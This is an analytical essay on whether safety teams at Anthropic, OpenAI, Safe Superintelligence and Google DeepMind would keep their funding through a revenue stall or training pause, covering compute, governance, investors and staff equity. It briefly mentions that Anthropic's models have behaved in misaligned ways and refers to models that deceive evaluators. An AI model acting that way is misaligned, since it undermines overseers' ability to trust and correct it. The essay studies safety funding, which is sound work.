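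Anthropic estimates that safety gets 6% of research compute. Applying that share to 66% of the third-quarter compute bill gives about $1.6 billion over a year. Outside contracts add $0.1 billion, a figure that is also invented. The whole budget is then $2.1 billion, excluding the chips that run misuse classifiers.

| Cut | Cash saved in a year | Share of the market-stall gap |
|---|---|---|
| Half the safety staff | $0.2 billion | 0.8% |
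| All the safety staff | $0.4 billion | 1.6% |
| All outside contracts | $0.1 billion | 0.4% |
| All safety compute, with the chips left idle | Nothing | 0% |

Compute is the largest item in the safety budget, but cutting it saves no cash while Anthropic has to pay for the chips anyway, so the company would gain only by using them for something that earns money. In the first half of 2026, each dollar Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue. At that rate, giving customers all of the safety team's compute would have brought in almost $11 billion, provided customers were waiting for it. In a stall, no customers are waiting, and the chips are worth very little to anyone outside the company.

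A safety team's main risk is therefore losing compute when revenue grows, as happened at OpenAI, and losing money for salaries when revenue stalls. In the flat year above, Anthropic's compute bill would rise by about $31 billion from its third-quarter rate. If a tenth of the extra capacity went to safety, the safety team's compute would nearly triple without taking existing chips from anyone else. Capability researchers would want the new chips too, and with sales stalled, they could argue that only a better model can revive them.

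Salaries are a small cost, but they are among the few that managers can still change. Compute makes up about three quarters of costs in the flat year, and contracts fix most of it. To save $5 billion from the remaining quarter, Anthropic would need to cut it by 22%. Applied evenly, this would remove 88 of the 400 safety staff and save $88 million. This would not require anyone to decide that safety mattered less, because an even cut is easier to defend inside a company than a list of exceptions. The finance department could also overlook a team that costs so little.

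Safeguards work also costs a lab revenue when it bans paying customers, and this loss does not appear in the safety budget. Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other AI labs that train their models on Claude's answers. In a flat year that would be $3.4 billion to $4.7 billion, around ten times the assumed safety payroll. A lab short of money would lose far more by banning all of these customers than it could save by dismissing its entire safety staff. It might therefore keep the staff but quietly ask them to enforce the terms less strictly.

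### Who could defend the budget

Anthropic's legal form gives its directors permission to spend money on safety. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with a stated purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors could cite this duty if investors complained about keeping a large alignment team through a bad year, but they could also cite it to justify cutting the team to keep Anthropic at the frontier. Under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they are the people least likely to sue over too little alignment research.

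The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose and can remove a majority of the board. Their appointees became a majority in April 2026, when they added Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. A board with this majority could in principle refuse a budget that made deep cuts to alignment research, or replace a chief executive who insisted on one. But management runs the company day to day, and the trustees would have to learn about a cut before they could object. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

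The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a single special share. Any four of them can decide an ordinary question. Each founder can sell or give away up to 98% of the shares they held at the offering without losing their say in how the special share is voted, so their power hardly depends on how much of the company they own. The special share carries no vote on the directors the Trust chooses.

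Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, although the Trust would run the company once enough founders had left. If he is right, employees could hold the deciding vote in a dispute over safety spending. Many of them care about safety, but their savings are also in Anthropic's shares. The company had 1.77 billion stock options outstanding before the offering, and options lose their value before shares do when the price falls. Employees voting in the second year of a stall would have to weigh safety against their own money.

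### The pause pledge Anthropic gave up

Anthropic once had a rule that gave its managers a reason to pay for safety work, as did the conditions that both labs set for restarting training in 2026. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set safety levels for its models. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models grew stronger faster than safeguards. The policy also allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them.

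*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay, traces how the rule weakened. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. On 24 February 2026, in the same month that it raised $30 billion, it published version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause. The new version has regular risk reports, outside expert review in certain cases, and a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic calls nonbinding. It also presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

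Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI, a research organisation, largely agreed. It considered an honest policy better than a promise nobody would keep, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. That is a fair defence of the change, but it also means Anthropic didn't expect to keep a costly safety commitment while its rivals carried on, which is the point that matters if revenue stops growing.

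Under version 3.2, the Trust can demand an outside review of the risk reports, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. This may protect one part of the safety budget, the contracts with outside evaluators, better than earlier versions did. But the Trust cannot require Anthropic to employ a certain number of alignment researchers.

Amodei made a new promise on the day of the listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he said Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not yield to business pressure. He added that the company would have to direct even more of its talent towards safety. Eleven days later he announced the six-week delay in training, which went further than version 3.0 of the company's written policy required. But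 the promise depends on the chief executive's intentions, so it is most reliable when the company has plenty of money, and he made it just after raising more than $100 billion.

### Protection from shareholders, and from everyone else

Anthropic looks well defended against ordinary shareholders, who can't outvote the founders or replace the majority of the board. Google, Microsoft and the other partners who bought shares privately have no vote on most matters. An activist investor who wanted to close the alignment team could do little except complain publicly and sell their shares. The first of the 88 risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have behaved in misaligned ways and may do so again, so safety work is easy to justify to investors as protection for the business.

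Shareholders' votes are only one source of pressure. Suppliers have contracts, so Anthropic owes Amazon its minimum even if every director would prefer to spend the money on alignment. Investors can also influence the company through the share price, since a lower price makes new capital more expensive and share options less effective at keeping staff. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites an estimate by PitchBook, a financial data company, that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. That is five to seven times the flat-year revenue in the stress test, and the first day's trading valued the company at about twice the May figure. If revenue stalled, that price would be very hard to justify.

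The people who control Anthropic may also agree with the investors about growth. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using its models to build better models, and the company claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He concludes that Anthropic won't slow down alone, beyond steps such as bringing evaluators inside the company. If the founders believe that their business can't survive without new models, they could cut alignment research themselves, even if shareholders can't force them to.

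A cut to alignment research would also be hard for outsiders to see, because Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides it between training, research and customers. Investors have shown little interest in such details before. Anthropic's valuation kept climbing while SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, lowered the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later.

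None of these arrangements reserves money for safety, but Anthropic has an asset it could use. Mint reports that Anthropic issued about 847 million shares to a wholly owned public benefit subsidiary, worth about $70 billion at the offering price. If the share price fell by three quarters in a stall, they would still be worth over $17 billion on paper, enough to pay 400 safety researchers for more than 40 years at the hypothetical salary above. Selling so many shares in a falling market would raise less, and Anthropic would have to decide that alignment research was a proper use of the proceeds. It could decide that now, while the share price is high and it isn't under pressure to choose between paying researchers and paying for compute.

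## OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence: safety work paid for by new investment

Anthropic raised enough money in November 2026 to pay for its safety team through a year without revenue growth. OpenAI has smaller sales than Anthropic and loses far more money. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that has raised about $8 billion, had no product on sale when it took its latest investment. The safety budgets at OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence therefore depend on what investors expect as well as on what customers buy.

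### How a pause reaches the budget through investors

Investors who buy part of a loss-making lab are paying for revenue it doesn't have yet. OpenAI expects about $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and has told investors that it could make about $105 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information relayed in NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). Its latest valuation, $1.25 trillion, is about 36 times the 2026 figure and 12 times the 2027 figure. If investors still paid 12 times next year's expected revenue but expected $50 billion instead of $105 billion, OpenAI would be worth about $600 billion, even if it hadn't lost any customers.

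The lower price would do little harm by itself, since OpenAI could raise $20 billion by selling about 3.4% of the company instead of 1.6%. The greater danger is that investors who have just seen the company lose half its value won't buy at any price until they know when growth will return. A lab could therefore lose its next funding round as soon as it announced a pause.

A shared pause is therefore harder than it looks for a lab that depends on sales. Customers might stay, but every lab would lose its expected growth at once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI, so investors would probably be losing money elsewhere just as the labs asked them for more.

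### OpenAI's shrinking round

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. In February, Amazon had committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank had committed $30 billion each (Nairametrics, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out going public that year, citing safety (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). The company instead sought at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value*, 2026).

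OpenAI got much less. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that investors had paid in about $11 billion by 6 November, at the lower valuation of $1.25 trillion, and that OpenAI hoped for at most $20 billion in total. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* gives $15 billion, citing CNBC, but The Information still counted $11 billion in early December. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) says that investors showed less interest than the company had expected. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June but hasn't set a date. Most of the figures for the autumn round come from unnamed sources, and OpenAI declined to comment on the November report.

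Bloomberg, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, attributed this to a fall in AI shares. Investors were worried about spending on infrastructure and about new obstacles to building data centres after the US midterm elections. They were reacting partly to a slowdown that no law had yet imposed, which is fairly good evidence that the prospect of a pause can make funding scarcer.

But OpenAI's sales had also stopped growing, and some investors may have known. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. The report relies partly on unnamed sources, who mostly blamed the poor reception of the company's latest model, GPT-6.2.

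These flat months probably overlapped with the training pause that OpenAI began in September. No frontier lab had come closer to pausing while its revenue was not growing, but a few weeks is too short a time to affect most budgets. OpenAI's response to the missed target is more informative.

### Projects that pay within six months

On 3 December Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff that the company's "north star" would be time-discounted revenue. This is the revenue a project should bring in, with later revenue counting for less:

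value today = Σ (revenue in year t) / (1 + r)^t

where r is the yearly discount rate. At an invented rate of 30%, $100 is worth $88 today if it arrives in six months, $59 in two years and $27 in five. Brockman also wanted most projects to aim for six months instead of two years, because "two years is an eternity in AI", as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, reports.

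Safeguards work can do well by this measure. OpenAI is preparing models for cybersecurity customers, and it can hardly sell those models without strong protections against misuse. Alignment research does badly because most of its benefit never becomes revenue for OpenAI, so a lower discount rate wouldn't help.

Brockman left room for exceptions. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* quotes him as telling staff to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission" and to "thread safety and security through everything we do". His examples of longer investments were drug development and keeping general reasoning models at the frontier. He expects those models to be the main basis of revenue for the next two years, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026). A manager could cite the mission to protect a five-year alignment project, or the company's most important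 metric to end it.

### What OpenAI would cut first

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Interfax-Ukraine. The Information expects OpenAI to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than the company forecast in February, and another $40 billion in 2027.

The 2027 forecast assumes that revenue triples. Expected revenue plus expected cash use gives a rough figure for planned spending, which helps show what happens if the revenue doesn't come. The table's figures are for 2027, in billions of dollars.

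| | OpenAI's forecast | Flat revenue | Flat revenue, spending held at the 2026 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 105 | 50 | 50 |
| Spending | 145 | 145 | 80 |
| Cash used | 40 | 95 | 30 |
| How long $130 billion would last at this rate | Over 3 years | 16 months | Over 4 years |

OpenAI said it had the $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. It didn't say that all of it was cash, so the true periods may be shorter.

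The $9 billion still missing from the autumn round would cover about five weeks in the second column, so a smaller round wouldn't force any cuts by itself. Flat revenue followed by a failed share offering would force cuts, because OpenAI has also committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Four years of flat revenue plus everything on its balance sheet would come to $330 billion, less than half of that commitment, before paying any salaries.

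OpenAI would have to start by cutting computing capacity, since no other expense is large enough. To get from the second column to the third, it would have to cancel or postpone $65 billion of spending in one year. Dismissing all of the roughly 200 safety staff in Olson's estimate would save $0.2 billion, at a hypothetical $1 million each.

Safety teams could still lose resources early. I expect a lab would first freeze hiring, then let contracts with outside evaluators lapse. Next, alignment projects that wouldn't produce results within six months would have to compete for funding with work that might revive sales. Testing and misuse filters would probably be safest from cuts, since new releases depend on them.

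Some of OpenAI's investors also sell it equipment or computing capacity. Nvidia does both, so a long pause in training would reduce the value of its shares in OpenAI and its chip sales to a major customer. It would therefore have good reason to refuse money to a lab that planned to stop training, but also to keep that customer out of bankruptcy. Suppliers might rescue OpenAI on the condition that it kept buying their chips, which would secure compute for the safety team but not money for its salaries.

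### Safe Superintelligence has cash and no sales

Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. The company describes its aim as "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. It plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. It treats safety and capabilities as problems to solve together, so its safety budget could be almost all of its spending or a small part of it, depending on which work is counted as safety.

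Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has total funding of $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, according to The Economist, as cited in Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (2026). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion. The Nvidia figure comes from a single unnamed source in Seetharaman's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (2026). Nvidia confirmed the investment in July without giving an amount, and said it would help increase SSI's compute tenfold (NVIDIA, 2026). SSI expects to do this within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). SSI had no product in July, though Globes reported in August that it might soon unveil one.

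Safe Superintelligence claims that its business model insulates safety from "short-term commercial pressures". That is true of pressure from customers, because the company has no sales to lose in a pause, no release date to meet and no need for chips to serve users. But when the company launched, Hetzner (2024) pointed out in Fortune that it hadn't explained how it would pay its bills and earn investors a return. Its investors have bought a share in a future superintelligence, and a long pause would delay the only thing that could repay them.

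How long its money would last depends mostly on compute. Suppose it has spent $1 billion of the $8 billion, pays $0.2 billion a year for staff and offices, and paid $0.3 billion a year for compute before the Nvidia deal. These spending figures are invented.

| Compute | Yearly spending | How long $7 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the old level | $0.5 billion | 14 years |
| Rises tenfold | $3.2 billion | 2.2 years |
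| Rises tenfold for a year, then returns to the old level | $3.2 billion, then $0.5 billion | 8.6 years |

The last row applies only if Safe Superintelligence's contracts let it return its chips. If they do, it is better placed than OpenAI for the first years of a pause, because it can shrink to a size its savings will support. OpenAI is better placed for a very long pause. The $0.2 billion for safety staff is 0.4% of its current revenue, so at that level of sales it could pay them indefinitely if suppliers released it from most of its computing bills. Safe Superintelligence would eventually need a product, a donor or another investor.

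### Staff who are paid in shares

Employees, like investors, have money that depends on growth. OpenAI's share-based pay came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Someone who receives half of their pay in shares loses 30% of their total pay if the share price falls by 60%. They could make up the loss by moving to a rival that is still training models, but if the labs paused together, the rival's shares would probably fall too.

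Safety researchers also own these shares, which gives the people who are supposed to raise the alarm a financial reason to stay quiet. A researcher who recommends that a lab stop training a model because it is too dangerous may greatly reduce their own pay and their colleagues' savings, though many would do so anyway.

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post written after Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, argues that labs will avoid pausing if they expect their best capability researchers to rebel or leave. Those researchers tend to have high status and valuable knowledge, so losing them would also speed up less careful competitors. The post recommends early warnings of a likely pause, an up-to-date restructuring plan, and paid leave, for several years if necessary.

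**Paying mainly in cash** would protect staff from a falling share price but use up the lab's money faster. If OpenAI replaced all its share-based pay with cash, it would spend about $10 billion more a year, and in the flat-revenue case its money would last about 15 months instead of 16. That seems a reasonable price for giving staff less to lose from a pause, but a small start-up competing for the same researchers could be unable to afford it.

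Buying back employees' shares would reduce their existing stake in scaling, but it would be expensive. If employees owned 10% of OpenAI (an invented figure), buying all their shares at the latest valuation would cost $125 billion, nearly its whole balance sheet. Other shareholders could also fairly object if managers who knew a pause was coming paid staff the old price. Buying after the price fell would cost less, but staff would already have lost the money. Small, regular buybacks in good years would avoid most of these problems.

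Giving each employee a "pause role", a safety project to join if training stops, costs almost nothing. The commenter who suggested it pointed out the main problem, that the useful work depends on what caused the pause. Responding to a theft of model weights takes different people than responding to a model that deceives its evaluators. Another commenter thought the switch would be easier than outsiders expect, because software companies reorganise often and the people who keep servers running wouldn't need to change jobs. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical staff in November supports this view, at least for a short pause.

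Paying 500 capability researchers $1 million each to stay at home would cost $0.5 billion a year, more than twice OpenAI's assumed safety payroll. Paid leave would keep their knowledge from rivals, but a sceptical commenter argued that the shortage of such people is temporary, because new researchers would enter the field and AI that automates research would eventually make those on leave less important.

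### Spending the remaining capital on safety

Under a more radical proposal, a lab that considers further progress too dangerous would stop capability work but stay open. It would spend its whole budget on safety research and international coordination until the money ran out. Some capability researchers could retrain, which might also make them less hostile to the plan.

The plan is attractive because of its scale. A budget of $7 billion would pay 500 people $1 million a year each for 14 years, if they used only compute they could get free. That is more people than Olson counted at all four labs she studied. The plan suits a lab like Safe Superintelligence, which has money in hand and might still be able to keep its costs low. It is a poor fit for OpenAI because suppliers have a claim on more money than the company has. If OpenAI tried to spend its $130 billion on alignment instead of paying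 for computing capacity, they could sue and perhaps force it into bankruptcy.

Shareholders have weaker claims than creditors. Directors usually have wide discretion over what a company works on, especially at a public benefit corporation such as OpenAI. But large investors often negotiate board seats or vetoes over a fundamental change of business, which could block the plan even if the law allowed it. Investors can also pay in stages. OpenAI had received only part of its autumn round by early December, and investors who hadn't yet paid would surely have tried to withdraw if it had announced that it would stop developing new models.

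Raising more money is the hardest problem. A lab that carried out the plan in full could expect to raise almost nothing from ordinary investors afterwards, so it would have to guess in advance how long alignment research will take. If it hired 1,000 people for three years and the work took ten, it would run out of money before solving alignment, and its researchers would have to look for jobs, quite possibly at labs that had never stopped.

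The plan is easier to finance if it includes a condition for restarting training. One commenter on the forum post wanted labs to be ready to move everyone to safety work so that they could phase out a pause sooner. Investors would be paying for a delayed product instead of an abandoned one, and some might wait if the research was going well. But investors would also press for an early restart. As the money ran down, the researchers would have a growing personal interest in finding that the next model was safe enough to train.

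## Google DeepMind: safety research paid for by Alphabet

Google DeepMind only has to convince its owner to keep funding it, while OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence need investors who are willing to wait for a return. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, for £400 million in 2014 and has funded it ever since. Google and its parent company, Alphabet, earn most of their revenue from advertising, which would still bring in money if every lab stopped training new models. Google DeepMind therefore ought to be the frontier lab best able to keep its safety staff through such a pause.

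Google DeepMind's main safety teams grew in 2023 while Alphabet was laying off about 12,000 people, which is some evidence that safety research can be shielded from cuts at the parent company. But Alphabet was also becoming more enthusiastic about AI that year, and it might treat these teams quite differently if it lost confidence in AI.

### A lab with one customer

DeepMind's UK company publishes yearly accounts. Its income comes from other Alphabet companies, which paid it £1,325 million for research and development in 2024, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for that year. DeepMind adds a margin when it calculates these fees. In simplified form:

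fee = cost × (1 + margin)

The fees exceeded the company's administrative costs by 7% in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 19% in 2024. Its profit thus depends largely on fees agreed between two parts of Alphabet, and it could keep reporting profits during a revenue stall even if AI earned Alphabet nothing. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with its UK arm, which made £20.3 million after tax in 2025 while the group lost billions (Világgazdaság, *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban*, 2026).

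The UK company also has little to gain from cutting safety work. If it charges its costs plus 10%, saving £10 million by dismissing safety researchers would reduce its fees by £11 million and its profit by £1 million. Only the rest of Alphabet would save money, so any pressure to cut would come from there.

DeepMind used to be funded more like a start-up with a single investor. In 2018 it lost £470.2 million and owed its owner an £883 million loan due within a year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind takes on billion-dollar debt and loses $572 million*. The next year, Google's Irish unit waived repayment of a £1.1 billion loan (BusinessLIVE, *Google's DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount*, 2020). DeepMind didn't count this as income. Under the accounting policy in its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), debt waived by a parent goes directly into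 equity as a capital contribution.

In 2020 DeepMind's revenue more than tripled and it made its first profit. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* mentions a suggestion of creative accounting. Alphabet supplied the money in either case, but it may have started paying for research as a customer instead of lending DeepMind money and writing it off.

| Year | Revenue (£ million) | Staff costs (£ million) | Profit or loss after tax (£ million) |
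|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 103 | 398 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | 468 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | – | 44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 969 | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 595 | 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 826 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,012 | 174 |

The 2019 staff costs come from The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* (2020). By 2024 the company was spending more than twice as much on staff, despite a sharp fall in 2022.

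Google's formal promise to DeepMind is much weaker than this history suggests. Google LLC gives written assurance that it will support the UK company for at least 12 months after the directors approve each year's accounts. Creditors can therefore expect DeepMind to pay its debts, but Google doesn't have to fund any particular amount of research and could close every safety team without breaking the promise.

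### What the UK accounts leave out

In April 2023 Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI research lab in California, to form Google DeepMind. The aim was to share knowledge and computing resources, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's 2022 financials reveal 39% cut in staff costs, 40% profit decrease*. DeepMind wrote in its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which covers the year of the merger, that the merger "had no impact on the operations of the company". Those accounts cover only one legal entity in Britain, and the lab now extends well beyond it, so the UK company's spending is an unknown share of the lab's total.

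Even the British figures are incomplete. DeepMind says in a statement on Alphabet's website that other Alphabet companies employ its staff and charge it for them. The figures also include almost no computers. At the end of 2024 DeepMind's equipment had a book value of £176,000, all of it furniture and fittings. The company used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, an average of about 0.8 megawatts, which is plausible for offices but far too little for training frontier models.

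DeepMind's costs other than staff fell from about £564 million in 2023 to £102 million in 2024. Its only explanation is that other Alphabet companies charged it less. Another part of Alphabet may now pay for computing that the missing £462 million used to cover, in which case research may have continued exactly as before. The lab may instead have had its resources cut deeply, and the published figures don't show which happened.

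### How many people work on safety

In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) describe their group as the lab's main team working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The group was split into AGI Alignment, which researched interpretability and how to supervise very capable models, and Frontier Safety, which worked on dangerous capabilities.

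These teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, according to a forum discussion of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. When a reader asked for the headcount, the team member who had calculated the growth rates replied that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. From these figures, the teams had about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023 and added between six and ten that year.

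The Effective Altruism Forum post's outside count of 30 for 2025 doesn't settle the number, because it is at the bottom of the lab's own range from a year earlier.

Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside list of the lab's safety work, includes seven groups. Most do alignment research or assess models for dangerous behaviour, but one, Mitigations, bans abusive accounts and trains models to refuse harmful requests. Whether a count of safety work includes such safeguards could make a large difference to the total.

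The main team's work has also moved closer to Google's products. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team was "fully in the midgame" and focused more on "landing things in production", which means getting its methods into the models Google uses. OpenAI moved its safety work in a similar direction through reorganisations that some of its researchers criticised. At Google DeepMind, the researchers who lead the team present the change as their own judgement. Rohin Shah, one of those leaders, argued in a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin that it is harder to implement safety work within the competing constraints of a frontier company than to decide what work to do.

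This focus probably makes the team harder to cut while Google is releasing models, because product managers can see what it does for them. In a long pause, the team would have fewer new models to use its methods in, and would again have to justify itself by its research.

### Alphabet's layoffs of 2023

DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, announced in January 2023 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs. The same month, DeepMind announced that it would close its office in Edmonton, Canada, the first it had opened outside Britain (Newsio, *Alphabet’s AI lab, DeepMind, cut employee costs by nearly 40% in 2022*, 2023).

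The 39% fall in staff costs in that headline is weaker evidence of cuts. It happened in 2022, before the layoffs, and DeepMind said the lower costs included "stock based compensation". Alphabet's share price fell by well over a third that year. If other Alphabet companies charged DeepMind for share awards at their market value, staff costs would have fallen without any job losses.

As a rough comparison, shares made up 65% of staff costs at OpenAI's UK arm in 2025, according to Világgazdaság. With that mix, a 40% fall in the share price would reduce staff costs by 26%. DeepMind probably relied less on shares than OpenAI does, so the fall in price alone is unlikely to account for the whole 39%. The rest could reflect smaller awards, fewer staff or a change in how Alphabet divided its costs.

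In 2023, DeepMind's staff costs and the headcount of its safety teams both rose by 39%, while Alphabet's total workforce shrank. The matching percentages are a coincidence, because the first measures spending at one British company and the second measures people across the merged lab. The safety figure is net of departures, so some safety researchers may have lost their jobs even though the teams grew.

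This supports the case for parent-funded labs, since a company under pressure to save money let a small safety team grow. But the evidence is clearly limited, because Alphabet was still very profitable. ChatGPT had also come out weeks before the layoffs and made AI more important to Google, so DeepMind was a high priority for funding. If the AI market stalled, AI would be the part of the business that disappointed, and DeepMind would be an obvious place to look for savings.

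### Why a parent might protect safety work

Alphabet could pay the salaries of 50 safety researchers for as long as it wanted. It doesn't depend on funding rounds, so it wouldn't have to explain to new investors why the next model was late. A shared pause in training would suit it particularly well, because Google's products would keep earning money and the lab could give its staff other work until the pause ended.

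Alphabet also gets more out of safety research than a smaller company would. Google can use a new method for detecting deceptive behaviour in search, office software and the AI services it sells to other businesses, while a lab that sells one family of models can use it only in those models. This weakens Trout's argument that companies underinvest because the benefits go to others, but it doesn't remove the problem, since Google's rivals can still read the papers. The first highlight in Shah and Farquhar's update is the team's influence on how other researchers treat the reasoning that models write down.

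Liability is another reason to expect a steadier budget. Unlike a start-up running out of money, Alphabet would still have its advertising business to lose in a lawsuit, and a court could make it pay damages that would bankrupt most AI companies.

Alphabet's protection would be weakest if Google DeepMind paused AI development on its own. Google could afford the pause, but if people took their questions to rivals' better chatbots, it could start to hurt the search business that was paying for it. Google was already months late with its strongest model in August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*. Executives who are trying to catch up are unlikely to choose a pause that would put them further behind.

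### Why the budget is still exposed

A safety team's low cost doesn't protect it from a uniform cut across all projects, or from an executive who closes a distant office without considering the work done there. A small budget can also shrink quickly in a good year. DeepMind's accounts show that its academic donations and sponsorships rose from £5.5 million in 2021 to £14.4 million in 2023, then fell to £3.9 million in 2024, when staff costs grew by 22%. This wasn't safety spending, and another Alphabet company may have taken over some of the payments, but outsiders would not have predicted the fall from Alphabet's finances.

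Compute is probably a bigger worry than salaries. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind compete for chips with the teams building Gemini, Google's main AI model, with Google's own products, and with customers of Google's cloud business, which rents out computing capacity. One of those customers is Anthropic, a rival lab whose minimum commitment to Google averages roughly $18 billion a year. When Google reserves chips for its own alignment researchers, it gives up the revenue it could earn by renting them to a customer like Anthropic.

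The people who settle these conflicts changed in August 2026. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and longtime head, gave up day-to-day management to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of Google's AI work from California and reports directly to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Insider.gr's *Google*, citing the Financial Times, describes the aim as moving from a culture of scientific research to a business based on AI products. The Straits Times adds that Google's spending puts Kavukcuoglu under pressure to deliver results quickly. These changes don't imply hostility to safety, and Hassabis still works on strategy. But the standing of a team's senior supporters matters. The compute shortage at OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got worse when Sutskever lost his influence at the company.

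It is hard to see who could stop Alphabet from cutting alignment research. Another company in the Alphabet group owns the only share in DeepMind's UK company, and Hassabis was not one of the UK company's two directors in 2024. Managers make the day-to-day decisions and report on compliance to Alphabet's board. The accounts contain no mention of anything like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The laws on frontier models apply to Google too, but they mainly protect testing and incident reporting.

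### How a fall in expectations would reach the lab

In February 2026 Google planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year on capital projects such as data centres, and Pichai said most of it was for Google DeepMind and cloud computing, according to Banker.bg's *Google планира да удвои разходите си за технологии за изкуствен интелект* (2026). By August the top of that range had risen to $205 billion. The $20 billion increase was about 15 times what DeepMind's UK company spent on staff in 2024.

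If Alphabet stopped expecting to earn this money back from AI, it could order fewer chips the following year. Halving a $205 billion budget would free more than $100 billion, enough to cover the UK company's staff costs for nearly 80 years. Alphabet is therefore unlikely to run so short of cash that it has to lay off safety researchers.

Cutting salaries raises reported profit faster than cutting capital spending, because a company spreads the cost of equipment over the years it expects to use it. If Alphabet does this evenly over five years (a simplification, since buildings last longer than chips), the $205 billion it spends in 2026 will reduce its profit by $41 billion a year, even if the chips sit idle. Cutting a dollar of new capital spending would then raise the next year's profit by only 20 cents, while cutting a dollar of salaries would raise it by the full dollar, ignoring severance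 pay and tax. Executives who want to reassure shareholders quickly therefore have a reason to lay people off even when the company has plenty of cash.

Alphabet is least able to protect DeepMind when the whole AI industry is in trouble. Its advertising income depends little on whether AI labs are growing, but its cloud computing income depends on customers such as Anthropic. If Anthropic's revenue stalled, Google might have to renegotiate a very large contract, and the Anthropic shares it owns would probably lose value. If labs paused together and were released from their computing contracts, Google would bear part of the cost.

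That situation would at least leave Google with spare chips for safety research. Because Google owns its chips, it couldn't save much by giving them up, as a lab that rents computing capacity could. Executives who had just seen a huge investment go wrong would decide whether safety researchers got them.

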